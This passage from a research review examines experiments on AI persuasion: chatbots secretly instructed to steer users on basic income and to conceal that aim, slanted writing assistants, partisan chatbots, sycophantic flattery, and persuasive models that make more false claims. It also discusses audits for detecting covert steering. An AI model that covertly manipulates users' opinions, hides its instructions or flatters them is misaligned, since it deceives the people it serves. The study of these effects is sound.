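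Other political topics would have offered fewer chances. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, but immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Figures from commercial chatbots are also low. They come from two reports on how Americans use Claude, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), and from 4.3 million public conversations with several chatbots that Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified:

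| Conversations | Subject | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, US, one week in September 2026 | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | Anthropic |
| Same week | Elections or voting | 0.51% | Anthropic |
| Same week | Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | Anthropic |
| Claude, US, Election Day 2026 | Politics, broadly defined | about 10% | Anthropic |
| Election Day 2026 | Elections or voting | more than 5% | Anthropic |
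| Experimental platform, August and September 2026 | The midterm elections | 0.74% | Velez and colleagues |
| Public collections, 2023–2025 | Any political content | 3.9% | Zu |

These are shares of conversations. The share of people is larger because one person may have hundreds of conversations a year. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports on a survey from mid-October, three weeks before the vote. A small share can also matter when the total is very large. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* notes that Facebook executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6% of what people saw in their feeds. Many people still thought that a service with billions of users could affect elections.

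The rise on Election Day matters more for covert persuasion than the low average does. Conversations about elections or voting were about ten times as common that day as in late September, so an operator who wanted to influence the vote would have had the most chances when people were deciding. Velez and colleagues ended their experiment five weeks before the election.

### Little said when an opening came

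The rarity of arguments explains only part of the small effect. If it explained all of it, people who received an argument should have moved about as far as those in the overt conversation.

Velez and colleagues estimated how far the argument moved the people it reached. They started with the average effect on the whole group, which random assignment makes trustworthy, and worked out how large the effect must have been on those people. They didn't compare people who asked the chatbot about poverty and taxes with people who asked it for recipes, because the two groups may already have thought differently about basic income. The comparison would have mixed up the chatbot's influence with those earlier views.

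The hidden instruction raised the share of people who encountered at least one argument for the chatbot's assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it influenced only those additional 51 people in every 100, they account for the whole average shift of 0.034, so they moved by an average of 0.034/0.51, or about 0.067. The published estimate, calculated from unrounded figures, is 0.068. That estimate would be slightly too high if people were also swayed by conversations in which the chatbot mentioned basic income without clearly taking its assigned side.

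An effect of 0.068 is less than a fifth of the overt effect. The tenfold gap between covert and overt persuasion therefore combines a factor of about two, because half the group never received an argument, with a factor of about five, because the argument had little effect on those who did.

A likely reason is that the chatbot said so little about basic income. It wrote a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat, and these appeared in answers to questions about something else. That is too short to include the many factual claims that make chatbots persuasive in longer debates.

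The effect was also no larger among people whose conversations gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them. Velez and colleagues ranked people by how many openings their conversations from the first four weeks would have offered. The top third went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third. With an effect this small, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups.

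Timing may also account for some of the gap. The researchers measured the overt effect straight after the conversation, whereas a covert remark could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before that survey, the covert effect was 0.099, almost three times the overall figure. This is only suggestive, because people in this subgroup selected themselves by what they wrote. The researchers cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the overt effect would have lasted.

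### How many users noticed

In the final survey, people rated how much they agreed that the platform was trying to persuade them and that it felt biased. The covert group agreed more strongly than people who had used the unmodified chatbot throughout, by 0.13 standard deviations for persuasion and 0.12 for bias. Both differences were only just statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions asked.

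Velez and colleagues write that participants noticed even this restrained treatment. That is true of the group average, but it doesn't show that most individuals noticed anything. If both groups' ratings followed bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen person from the covert group would have given a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

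The average also includes the 40% who never saw a mention of basic income and so had nothing to notice. If the entire rise came from the other 60%, their suspicion went up by about 0.22 points on the five-point scale instead of 0.13. That increase could mean that 11 in 100 went from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, while the other 89 noticed nothing. It could also mean that 22 in 100 moved from "somewhat disagree" to the neutral midpoint, which is weak evidence that they detected the persuasion. The overall average therefore understates suspicion among exposed users, but even the corrected figure is consistent with a large majority of them missing the steering.

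Participants were never asked what the chatbot had been promoting, so some of those who called it biased may have had basic income in mind, while others may have been annoyed by something else in its answers. The repeated questions about basic income in the weekly surveys may also have made the steering easier to spot than it would normally be, because people who have just answered a question on a subject are more likely to notice when a chatbot brings it up.

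Asking the chatbot directly would probably not have helped. In simulated conversations, DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, kept its instructions confidential when asked about them.

The overt conversation was far easier to recognise as persuasion. People rated that chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them, and 1.28 higher on bias, than the comparison group rated the chatbot that talked about autumn. Assuming bell curves again, a randomly chosen person from the overt group would have been more suspicious than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 86% of the time. Recognising the attempt did not stop people from changing their minds, since the same conversation moved opinion by 0.36.

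Users of the covert chatbot were slightly less willing to recommend the platform or to keep using it, by 0.13 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Neither their trust in it nor the number of messages they sent fell, though the message count is weak evidence because the researchers paid participants $4 for every week with at least ten conversations. Perhaps enthusiasm fell while trust held steady because people still believed the answers but found the digressions into economic policy tiresome.

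Velez and colleagues see the risk of losing users as a commercial deterrent to steering them. They also gave a model trained to predict human preferences pairs of replies to the same message, one written under the covert instruction and one under the overt instruction. In 80% of the cases where the overt reply brought up basic income, the model predicted that people would prefer the covert reply. Pushing harder would probably annoy people more, but a small drop in stated willingness to use a research platform doesn't show that customers would abandon a product they rely on.

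### Whether hidden persuasion has to be weak

Velez and colleagues conclude that rewriting a chatbot's instructions may not be enough to persuade people strongly without their noticing. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise its topic more often or argue for it more forcefully, and users would be more likely to notice either. Consistent with this, covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of overt persuasion and raised about a twelfth as much suspicion.

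But the argument holds only if the chatbot has to change the subject. Shoppers who ask for a novel have already raised the topic, and with them a sales pitch kept about 40% of its effect when concealed, with almost no increase in reports of bias.

A July test on the same platform, run before the main experiment, supports the same conclusion. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, they instructed the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health, leave out harms and caveats, phrase web searches to find favourable evidence, and never reveal its aim. The other half got a balanced account. The one-sided chatbot moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, five times the effect of covert persuasion on opinions about basic income.

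Velez and colleagues treat this as close to overt persuasion because they had told people what to discuss. But users knew the topic and not the slant, so the persuasion was still covert in the sense that matters for detection. The effect had shrunk to 0.10 three weeks later and was indistinguishable from zero after nine. One exception was agreement that scientists consider social media harmful, which was still about 0.1 standard deviations lower after eight weeks. The researchers added their questions about bias and persuasion only in September, so the test can't show how many people noticed.

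The conclusion is therefore convincing for a chatbot that has to slip its message into unrelated conversations, but much less so for one whose users ask about the topic themselves. Velez and colleagues reply that few people do ask, and that those who raise politics tend to be the most engaged and hardest to persuade. That may hold for well-known national issues, but even an engaged voter may know nothing about the candidates for a county court. Anthropic found that in the 2026 midterms, users who asked Claude about judicial races or ballot measures were far more likely to want help choosing than those who asked about prominent contests.

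The experiment has other limits that could have made the effect larger or smaller. It covered one topic, on which opinions should be unusually easy to move, and paid people to chat. A similar instruction would probably change opinions less on a polarised issue. But the instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive, which a determined company could do. Participants also knew they might see persuasive material, which may have both raised their suspicion and reduced the effect.

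Other writers had already doubted that success in the laboratory would carry over to daily life. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that it has not, because there is no sign of powerful AI persuasion outside studies. This argument is reasonable for overt campaigns but weaker for covert ones, since the public doesn't notice a covert campaign that succeeds.

### What auditors could see that users miss

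Covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in the chatbot's replies, so Velez and colleagues propose that independent auditors repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers change or become more political.

Auditors are better placed than users to notice covert persuasion because they can compare many answers. A typical user in the covert group saw about two mentions of basic income in 65 conversations, and had no way of knowing that an unmodified chatbot would have left them out. Across the whole experiment, the modified chatbot argued its assigned side in 1.21 conversations per person, compared with about 0.01 for unmodified chatbots.

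An auditor could reveal this difference quickly by choosing suitable questions. When the researchers tried the final instruction on 100 opening messages, the chatbot raised basic income in 30% of conversations when arguing for the policy and 23% when arguing against it. Anyone who compared these answers with answers to the same messages from before the instruction was added would have seen mentions of basic income go from rare to about a quarter of answers. They could have found this without suspecting basic income in advance, by counting which terms had become more common.

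Outside groups already test chatbots in a similar way, though mostly for accuracy. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) examines how well AI platforms answer voters' questions. CyberScoop reports on repeated tests in which two models' error rates fell to zero by 2026. In the same tests, ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of the candidates in current primaries for governor 88.9% of the time. An auditor who looked only for false statements would have passed those answers, and would also pass a chatbot that used one-sided framing. Catching such slant requires a standard for what a complete answer contains, which is much harder to agree on for a question about tax policy than for a list of candidates.

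A company could also steer only some of its users. The chatbot in the experiment argued for basic income with some people and against it with others, depending on their earlier answers, so the opposing slants would have partly cancelled out if an auditor had averaged them over all users. If an operator targeted only one state, or only accounts with a long history, an auditor using a new account might see ordinary answers.

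Researchers can get around this by studying real conversations, but they need the company's permission. Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, analyse roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 under privacy protections. The groups chose their own questions, and Anthropic could review their work only for matters such as privacy, confidential information and accuracy. A company that was secretly steering its users would have little reason to allow this.

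Publishing system prompts is a simpler safeguard, and xAI posted Grok's on the code-sharing site GitHub after the events of May 2025. This works only if the published prompt is the one in use, and xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder (2025). A slant from a model's training would not appear in the prompt. If it had been there since the model's release, auditors would also have no earlier answers from that model to compare it with.

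## Biased assistants that were asked for help, not for an argument

The chatbot in the eight-week experiment could try to persuade people only after they brought up work or money. A writing assistant can do so from the start, because the user has already picked the subject and is looking for something to say about it. Users also have little reason to be on guard, because someone who asks for help with an essay or a budget wants to finish the task and treats the assistant's words as material to use.

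Awareness can fail in three ways. People may not see that the assistant leans to one side. They may see the slant but deny that it affects them. Or they may see it and move towards the assistant's side anyway. Pointing out a slant can only help people who had missed it.

### Essays written with slanted suggestions

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people for *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Participants wrote a short essay in a program that looked like an ordinary word processor. As they typed, suggestions of about 24 words appeared, and pressing tab added them to the essay.

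In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help, and another got suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests. A third group read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without the assistant. Everyone finished with a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones, to hide what the researchers were studying.

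The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The researchers had asked for people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's opinion changed.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant beginning an essay on whether the death penalty should be illegal with "In my view". The assistant continued that it should be, because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Many people sincerely make this familiar legal argument, but the assistant was slanted because it offered the same side's arguments every time.

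The essay writers' opinions moved towards the assistant's side by almost half a point on a five-point scale. That is about as far as the single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions on basic income, and much further than the eight weeks of covert remarks did. The comparison is rough because the topics differ and nobody checked whether the essay writers' new opinions lasted.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had first tried the method on a single question, whether social media is good for society, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to reply to a mock Reddit discussion, either alone or with a GPT-3 assistant that argued for one side and offered a continuation whenever the writer paused. Another 500 people judged the opinion expressed in each sentence of the replies. Both the replies and the writers' answers in a later survey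 moved towards the assistant's side.

Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion. They compare it to a default option on a form, because the assistant makes one opinion easier to express than another. A model can have such a slant by accident.

The assistant in this experiment probably promoted its opinion more persistently than an accidentally biased one would. In early trials, the model dropped its assigned opinion when a writer argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a hidden reminder before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant would have no such reminder and might drop its slant when a writer has firm views. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a determined operator could do than of how the autocomplete in most people's email affects them.

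### What the writers noticed

About three quarters of the people who had the assistant's help in the 2026 experiments agreed that its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. A majority had missed the bias in 2023 too, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). These results are the best evidence that people often don't notice bias.

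The share of participants who missed the bias is less certain than it looks. "Reasonable and balanced" combines two judgements, so a writer who found the suggestions sensible but one-sided could not answer accurately. Survey participants also tend to agree with whatever statement they see. The comparison groups in 2023 and in the first 2026 experiment had no assistant, so they can't show how many people would have called an unbiased one balanced. The denials of influence are harder to dismiss, because a tendency to agree would have made people more likely to say they had been influenced.

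Even so, most of the people who denied any influence had probably judged the suggestions to be balanced, so they had no reason to suspect that a slant had swayed them. Their denials therefore don't show that they saw the slant and thought themselves immune. Researchers would have to report the two answers together to show how many people saw the slant and still denied its effect.

The second experiment also tested whether telling people about the bias reduced its effect. The researchers warned some participants before they started writing and told others immediately afterwards. Neither group's views shifted any less than those of people who were told nothing. "Nothing helped", said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

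Because the warning was randomly assigned, this is good evidence that knowing about a slant in general does not cancel its effect. It is weaker evidence about people who have recognised the slant for themselves. Naaman said that participants were told the AI would be biased, while Science News likens the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. If the warning did not say which way the assistant leaned, participants had to work that out from suggestions that most people considered balanced. The sample was also small for this purpose, with 1,097 people divided among four topics and several groups, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from the warning.

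Warnings sometimes help. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a warning made a chatbot that argued openly less persuasive. Williams-Ceci suspects that people using a writing assistant may need the warning beside each suggestion, when they are deciding whether to accept it.

### Advice from a partisan chatbot

People were much better at spotting bias when Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked them about it directly. The researchers recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and randomly assigned each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The partisan versions had hidden instructions to respond as a "radical" Democrat or Republican but avoid words such as "liberal" and "conservative".

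In one of two tasks, each participant had to learn about two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, or the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against wildlife trafficking. People used the chatbot much like a search engine. About four in five began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion.

In the other task, participants played a mayor with leftover money to divide among public safety, veterans, schools and welfare. They proposed a split, got the chatbot's feedback, and then made a final decision. Here 48% asked what the chatbot thought.

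The partisan versions swayed people in both tasks, often against their own party's position. Democrats with the conservative chatbot took 8.4 percentage points of the budget away from schools and welfare and gave nearly the same amount to public safety and veterans. Republicans with the liberal chatbot moved 8.4 points in the opposite direction. These figures compare allocations before and after using the chatbot, but most of the differences from the neutral chatbot were also statistically significant.

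On the obscure topics, five of eight comparisons with the neutral chatbot showed a significant shift towards the biased chatbot's side. Republicans hardly moved when the conservative version praised conservative policies, probably because they already agreed. The liberal version did not further increase support for liberal policies because the neutral one had already made both parties more favourable to them. The neutral model may have been slanted, or people may have liked a law against wildlife trafficking once they knew what it was.

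Fisher and colleagues looked for the cause in the budget conversations. The three versions did not differ significantly in their persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values or to authority, but they stressed different aspects of the decision. The conservative and liberal versions again used one-sided framing, with the conservative one talking about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices and the liberal one about a fairer society.

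Afterwards, 54% of the people with a partisan chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased. The published counts imply that about 17 of the 111 people with the neutral version (15%) said the same. About 45% noticed the bias after the correction for false alarms used earlier, compared with roughly 13% of shoppers who noticed the persuasive sales chat.

Several things may have made this bias easier to spot. Americans are used to looking for party slant, the chatbot was instructed to act as a radical, and participants had talked with it about three subjects before they answered. Participants also only had to say whether the models were biased "in any way", so they could answer yes without knowing which side the chatbot favoured.

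In both tasks, people who noticed the bias were swayed about as much as people who didn't. This is the most direct evidence that people can see a slant and follow it anyway, but the sample was too small to rule out partial protection, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. They also couldn't randomly assign who noticed. Some people may have noticed the bias because the chatbot was pushing them especially hard, in which case noticing could have reduced its influence without the comparison showing it.

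The warning experiment has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Researchers randomly chose whom to tell about the bias, but those people may never have seen it for themselves. Neither experiment found that awareness of a slant protected people, which makes it more likely that awareness is a poor defence, at least when the user still needs the assistant's help. A person who knows almost nothing about the Lacey Act can distrust the chatbot and still have nothing else to base an opinion on.

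Knowing about AI may help a little more. On the conservative topics, the bias had less effect on Democrats who rated themselves more knowledgeable about AI than most people. The evidence elsewhere was weak, though, and people who consider themselves knowledgeable may differ from others in many other ways.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested this by assigning the knowledge at random. Half of their 274 participants took an interactive tutorial in which they played a language model in training, and the other half watched a video on the history of AI. All of them then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or recommended a hotel. The tutorial reduced the odds that the chatbot succeeded by 42%. If the chatbot had succeeded with half of the people who watched the video, it would have succeeded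 with about 37% of those who took the tutorial.

The result only just reached statistical significance. The tutorial also included examples of manipulation and had participants choose persuasive messages themselves, so practice at recognising persuasion may have mattered more than understanding how models work. Success rates fell for both the charity and the chatbot that tried to get people's money, which suggests that the tutorial made people warier in general.

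### A voice assistant that flatters and disagrees

A biased assistant can also be pleasant. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 452 people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The researchers instructed one version to support "not far enough" and another to support "too far", and gave a third no stance. They told the first two to maintain their stance "if tenable", but didn't tell any version to persuade anyone. A comparison group of 164 people recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

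Opinions moved towards the assigned side in both cases, though by different amounts:

| Assistant's stance | Shift on a 0–10 scale, relative to the comparison group | Conversations in which it gave new evidence | Conversations in which it addressed the user's own reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" | 98% | 85% |
| None | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | 73% | 74% |
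| Too far | 0.38 towards "too far" | 88% | 52% |

The shifts apply to a person who started in the middle of the scale. The "not far enough" assistant had a larger effect on people who disagreed with it. Going by the published model, it would move someone who started at 8 by about 1.7 points and someone who started at 2 by 0.2. This may be partly because a person at 2 has little room to move.

Frantzi and colleagues think that GPT-4o already leaned towards "not far enough" and therefore argued that side better. The shift produced by the version with no stance supports this. But they acknowledge that good arguments for "too far" may be scarcer. Some people may also have given the answer they thought more respectable.

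Users did not seem to notice that the arguments differed in quality. When people disagreed with the "too far" assistant, it addressed their reasons in only about a quarter of conversations, and often hedged or changed the subject. Its users enjoyed the conversation somewhat less than users of the other versions did, but rated it about as persuasive. Nobody asked them whether the assistant was biased, so the experiment does not measure whether they noticed the bias. It does show that people's impression of how persuasive a chatbot is can be a poor guide to how much it changed their views.

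Flattery may explain why. To measure it separately from the assistant's arguments, the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each transcript and mark the assistant as sycophantic if it showed at least two signs of excessive agreeableness, such as heaping on praise or dropping a challenge when the user resisted. An assistant could be marked sycophantic even if it disagreed with the user throughout.

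About nine conversations in ten did. Users in those conversations felt more in agreement with the assistant (by 2.7 points on a 0–10 scale), were in a better mood afterwards (1.9 points) and found the conversation more persuasive (1.7 points), but their opinions did not change measurably more than other users' did. This helps explain how an assistant can disagree without seeming to. Of all the users, 63% said that the assistant had supported their view and only 18% that it had opposed it, although two of the three versions had been randomly assigned a side.

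The finding that flattery doesn't persuade is less secure. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of flattery, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The analysis also measured movement along the scale rather than movement towards the assistant's side. If flattery helped both partisan versions, it would have pushed opinions in opposite directions, so the effects would have partly cancelled out. The data do support an association between flattery and feeling persuaded.

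### Whether the writers persuaded themselves

People in the writing experiments may instead have changed their minds mainly because they had written the words themselves, rather than because of the assistant's arguments. If so, the results would not apply to chatbots that only answer questions.

Williams-Ceci described to Dolan several versions of this idea from psychology. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have just written, or infer their opinion from it. Writing may also keep one side's arguments at the front of their minds. Only the last version could easily work on someone who read the suggestions but rejected them.

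People who read the arguments as a list changed their opinions less than people who met the same kind of argument while writing. This is the strongest evidence that information alone does not explain the whole effect. But people can skim a list, whereas they have to decide whether to accept a suggestion that appears mid-sentence, so the difference may come more from paying attention to the arguments than from writing the text themselves.

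However, roughly 30% of the people who had the assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its words, and their opinions also shifted. They may still have picked up its arguments and put them in their own words. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), researchers don't understand in detail how slanted suggestions bring new ideas into a text.

The other experiments indicate that writing or speaking is not enough by itself to shift opinions. People who wrote essays without the assistant in the second experiment did not shift, and those who recorded their views on feminism moved by only 0.2 points. A slanted assistant can influence people who write nothing slanted themselves, though writing the words probably strengthens the effect. Most of the people who asked about covenant marriage and the Lacey Act typed short factual questions, and the answers still changed their opinions.

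Authorship may matter more for whether people notice the influence. A reader can ask who wrote a text and why, but a writer who has accepted a suggestion sees it in their own essay. Naaman told AIhub that writing with an assistant feels like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid", and now turns to AI only after writing down some thoughts. None of these experiments tested that habit, but it would give writers a record of what they thought before using the assistant, which most of the participants lacked.

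## Political persuasion by volume of facts

The slanted writing assistants offered about 24 words at a time, and the covert chatbot added a sentence or two about basic income. A chatbot that argues openly can make dozens of factual claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared many such chatbots in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025) and found that those that made more claims tended to be more persuasive.

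The study consisted of three standard experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated policy statements from 0 to 100. One statement, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr later reused, favoured a flat tax rate even if some people on lower incomes paid more. Participants could stop after two exchanges but continued for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

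The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the statement. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained about 40% of the shift. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, about three points less than a conversation did.

### Eight ways to argue

For each conversation, software randomly picked one of eight sets of instructions for the model. The simplest told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Others had it tell stories, point out that many people agreed, or present the policy in terms of the user's moral values, which researchers call moral reframing. Another, called deep canvassing, had the model draw out the user's views at length before arguing. The information prompt told the model to lead with its best evidence, concentrate on facts the user was unlikely to know, cite specific studies, and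 rely on logic rather than emotion.

The information prompt worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than the plain prompt's 8.34. The second-best prompt beat the plain prompt by only 1.37 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain prompt.

This result goes against theories of politically motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it suits their side. If those theories were right, appeals to the listener's identity and values should persuade better. However, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their result applies only to chatbots. People may find an AI's stories or sympathy less convincing than a human's, so deep canvassing could still work better for a volunteer going door to door.

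Two features that people often worry about had smaller effects. Tailoring the argument to the individual user added 0.43 points, and training a model with ten times the computing power added 1.59. By comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. OpenAI had changed only the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves in conversation.

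### Counting and scoring the claims

The researchers measured information density by having GPT-4o list the fact-checkable claims in every message the persuasive chatbots had sent. It found 466,769 claims in 668,823 messages, an average of 0.70 per message. A second version of GPT-4o, which could search the web, then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links to its sources. The average score was 77, and 81% of the claims scored above 50, the threshold the researchers used to count a claim as accurate.

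Hackenburg and colleagues checked this procedure by giving 198 of the messages to two professional fact-checkers. The automatic counts correlated with the human ones at 0.87, and the accuracy scores at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

That is good enough for comparing one kind of chatbot with another, but the absolute accuracy figures are less certain. Correlation measures whether two judges' scores rise and fall together, so a program that marked every claim ten points too low would still correlate perfectly with the humans. The researchers also chose messages that ranged evenly from no claims to ten and from very inaccurate to very accurate. Judges agree more easily on such a varied set than on ordinary messages, most of which are largely right. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so nobody checked how well the program scored messages from the other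 models.

The scores also can't reveal one-sided framing, as in the tram example.

### What one more claim is worth

To test whether claims persuade, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the prompts, which they had assigned at random, rather than individual conversations. Comparing conversations would be a poor test because someone who is curious about a policy may ask more questions, hear more claims in reply, and have been easier to persuade all along. For each prompt, they calculated the average number of claims per conversation and people's average opinion afterwards, then fitted a line through the results. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

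The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. At 0.30 points per claim, the line predicts that going from 10 claims to 25 adds 4.5 points, almost half the average effect of a conversation in the study. The ends of the interval give increases of 3.5 and 5.7 points.

The correlation between claims and persuasion is much less certain than the slope. The estimate is 0.77, but the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, or from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one. The interval is so wide because each round of the study compared only eight prompts, and eight points can fall close to a line by chance.

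Even a perfect correlation between claims and persuasion would not show that each added claim raises persuasion by 0.30 points. Random assignment shows that the information prompt increased both the number of claims and persuasion, but the claims may not have caused the persuasion. The prompt also included instructions to use analogies, correct common misconceptions and build a logical case, any of which might have swayed people.

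Another result from the same study suggests that the number of claims explains only part of a chatbot's persuasiveness. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, a program that predicts which reply will change a user's opinion most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made two open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for 0.35 points, or about 15% of the gain. The reward model must have picked replies that were more persuasive for some other reason, perhaps because their facts were more relevant or more clearly explained.

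Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in persuasion information density could explain. They compared three regressions that predict people's final opinions. The first uses little more than the opinions people started with. The second adds the number of claims expected from each combination of model, prompt and training, and the third adds the best available prediction of how persuasive that combination is. If *R*² is the share of variation that a regression accounts for, the result is

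share explained = (*R*² with claims − *R*² at baseline) / (*R*² with best prediction − *R*² at baseline).

This came to 44% across all the combinations, and 75% among models that had kept their developers' own training, such as GPT-4o and Grok 3. The figures describe differences between chatbots, such as GPT-4o with the information prompt being more persuasive than a small model telling stories. They don't explain why one person moved by 30 points and another didn't move at all after talking to the same chatbot. They also have the same weakness as the slope, because they count anything that tends to accompany a large number of claims as an effect of the claims.

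A direct test would have the same model argue the same case with 10 claims for some people and 25 for others. A later experiment that slowed an AI to human speed came closer to this.

### More claims, and more of them wrong

The information prompt made the most persuasive models less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims with the information prompt | Accurate claims with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
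| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4.5 did much better in the third experiment than in the second, so the exact percentages evidently depend on more than the model and the prompt, but the drop of 10 to 16 points appears every time.

The number of true claims also rose, which the percentages alone don't show. With the information prompt, GPT-4o made about 25 claims, of which 62% were accurate, or about 15 true claims and 10 false ones. With the other prompts, it made at most 8 true claims and about 2 false ones. People who talked to the information-prompted version therefore received far more false claims and about twice as many true ones, and either could have persuaded them.

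The pattern was similar when the researchers looked for the most persuasive combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation. They used machine learning to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% for an average conversation. This works out to nearly seven false claims and about 16 true ones, compared with about one false claim and five true ones in an average conversation.

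Among open-source models that the researchers trained in the same way, the larger ones made fewer errors. But more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims in the second experiment were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which was over two years older. The difference probably comes from how the developers trained each model to converse.

The wording of the information prompt may explain why errors increased. A model that has to offer facts the user probably doesn't know soon has to turn to obscure studies and local statistics, which appear less often in its training data and which it is more likely to get wrong. Specific claims are also easier to prove wrong. "Crime has fallen in recent years" can pass a fact-check without an exact figure, but "burglary fell by 17% in 2019" is wrong if the true figure was 9%.

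### Whether falsehood itself persuades

A more troubling explanation is that the models became persuasive because they made false claims. An invented statistic can support an argument more strongly than the real figures do.

To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 percentage points higher than with the ordinary information prompt. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published p-value implies a 95% interval from a loss of about 1.7 points to a gain of 0.3, so the instruction to fabricate is unlikely to have helped much.

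This is a weak test of whether false claims are more persuasive, however, because the model hardly followed the instruction to lie. The share of claims that were false rose by only 2.51 percentage points, or about half a claim in a conversation with 20. Even if a false claim moved opinion by 0.60 points and a true one by 0.30, replacing half a true claim with a false one would add just 0.15 points, which the experiment could not have detected. The result shows that telling this model to lie didn't make it more persuasive, but it is little evidence about a model that lied in every sentence.

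In a second analysis, which covered all the combinations in the study, the researchers predicted the average change in opinion from the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. Suppose two chatbots each make 20 claims, but one gets 4 wrong and the other 8. If falsehoods persuade better than truths, the second should change opinions more. None of the three experiments showed a significant advantage for false claims. But the two counts tend to rise together, so their effects are hard to separate and the analysis could have missed a small advantage.

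Other changes to the models also altered both persuasion and accuracy:

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the replies that the reward model preferred | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Using the newer version of GPT-4o | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |
| Training open-source models to imitate successful conversations | +0.26 points (could be chance) | +4.89 points |
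| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to fabricate | −0.73 points (could be chance) | −2.51 points |

The errors themselves do not appear to have made the models persuasive. Models that learned to imitate successful conversations became nearly five points more accurate without becoming less persuasive, and models told to fabricate made more errors without becoming more persuasive. Accuracy and persuasion moved in opposite directions only in the first two rows of the table, where the models also changed in other ways.

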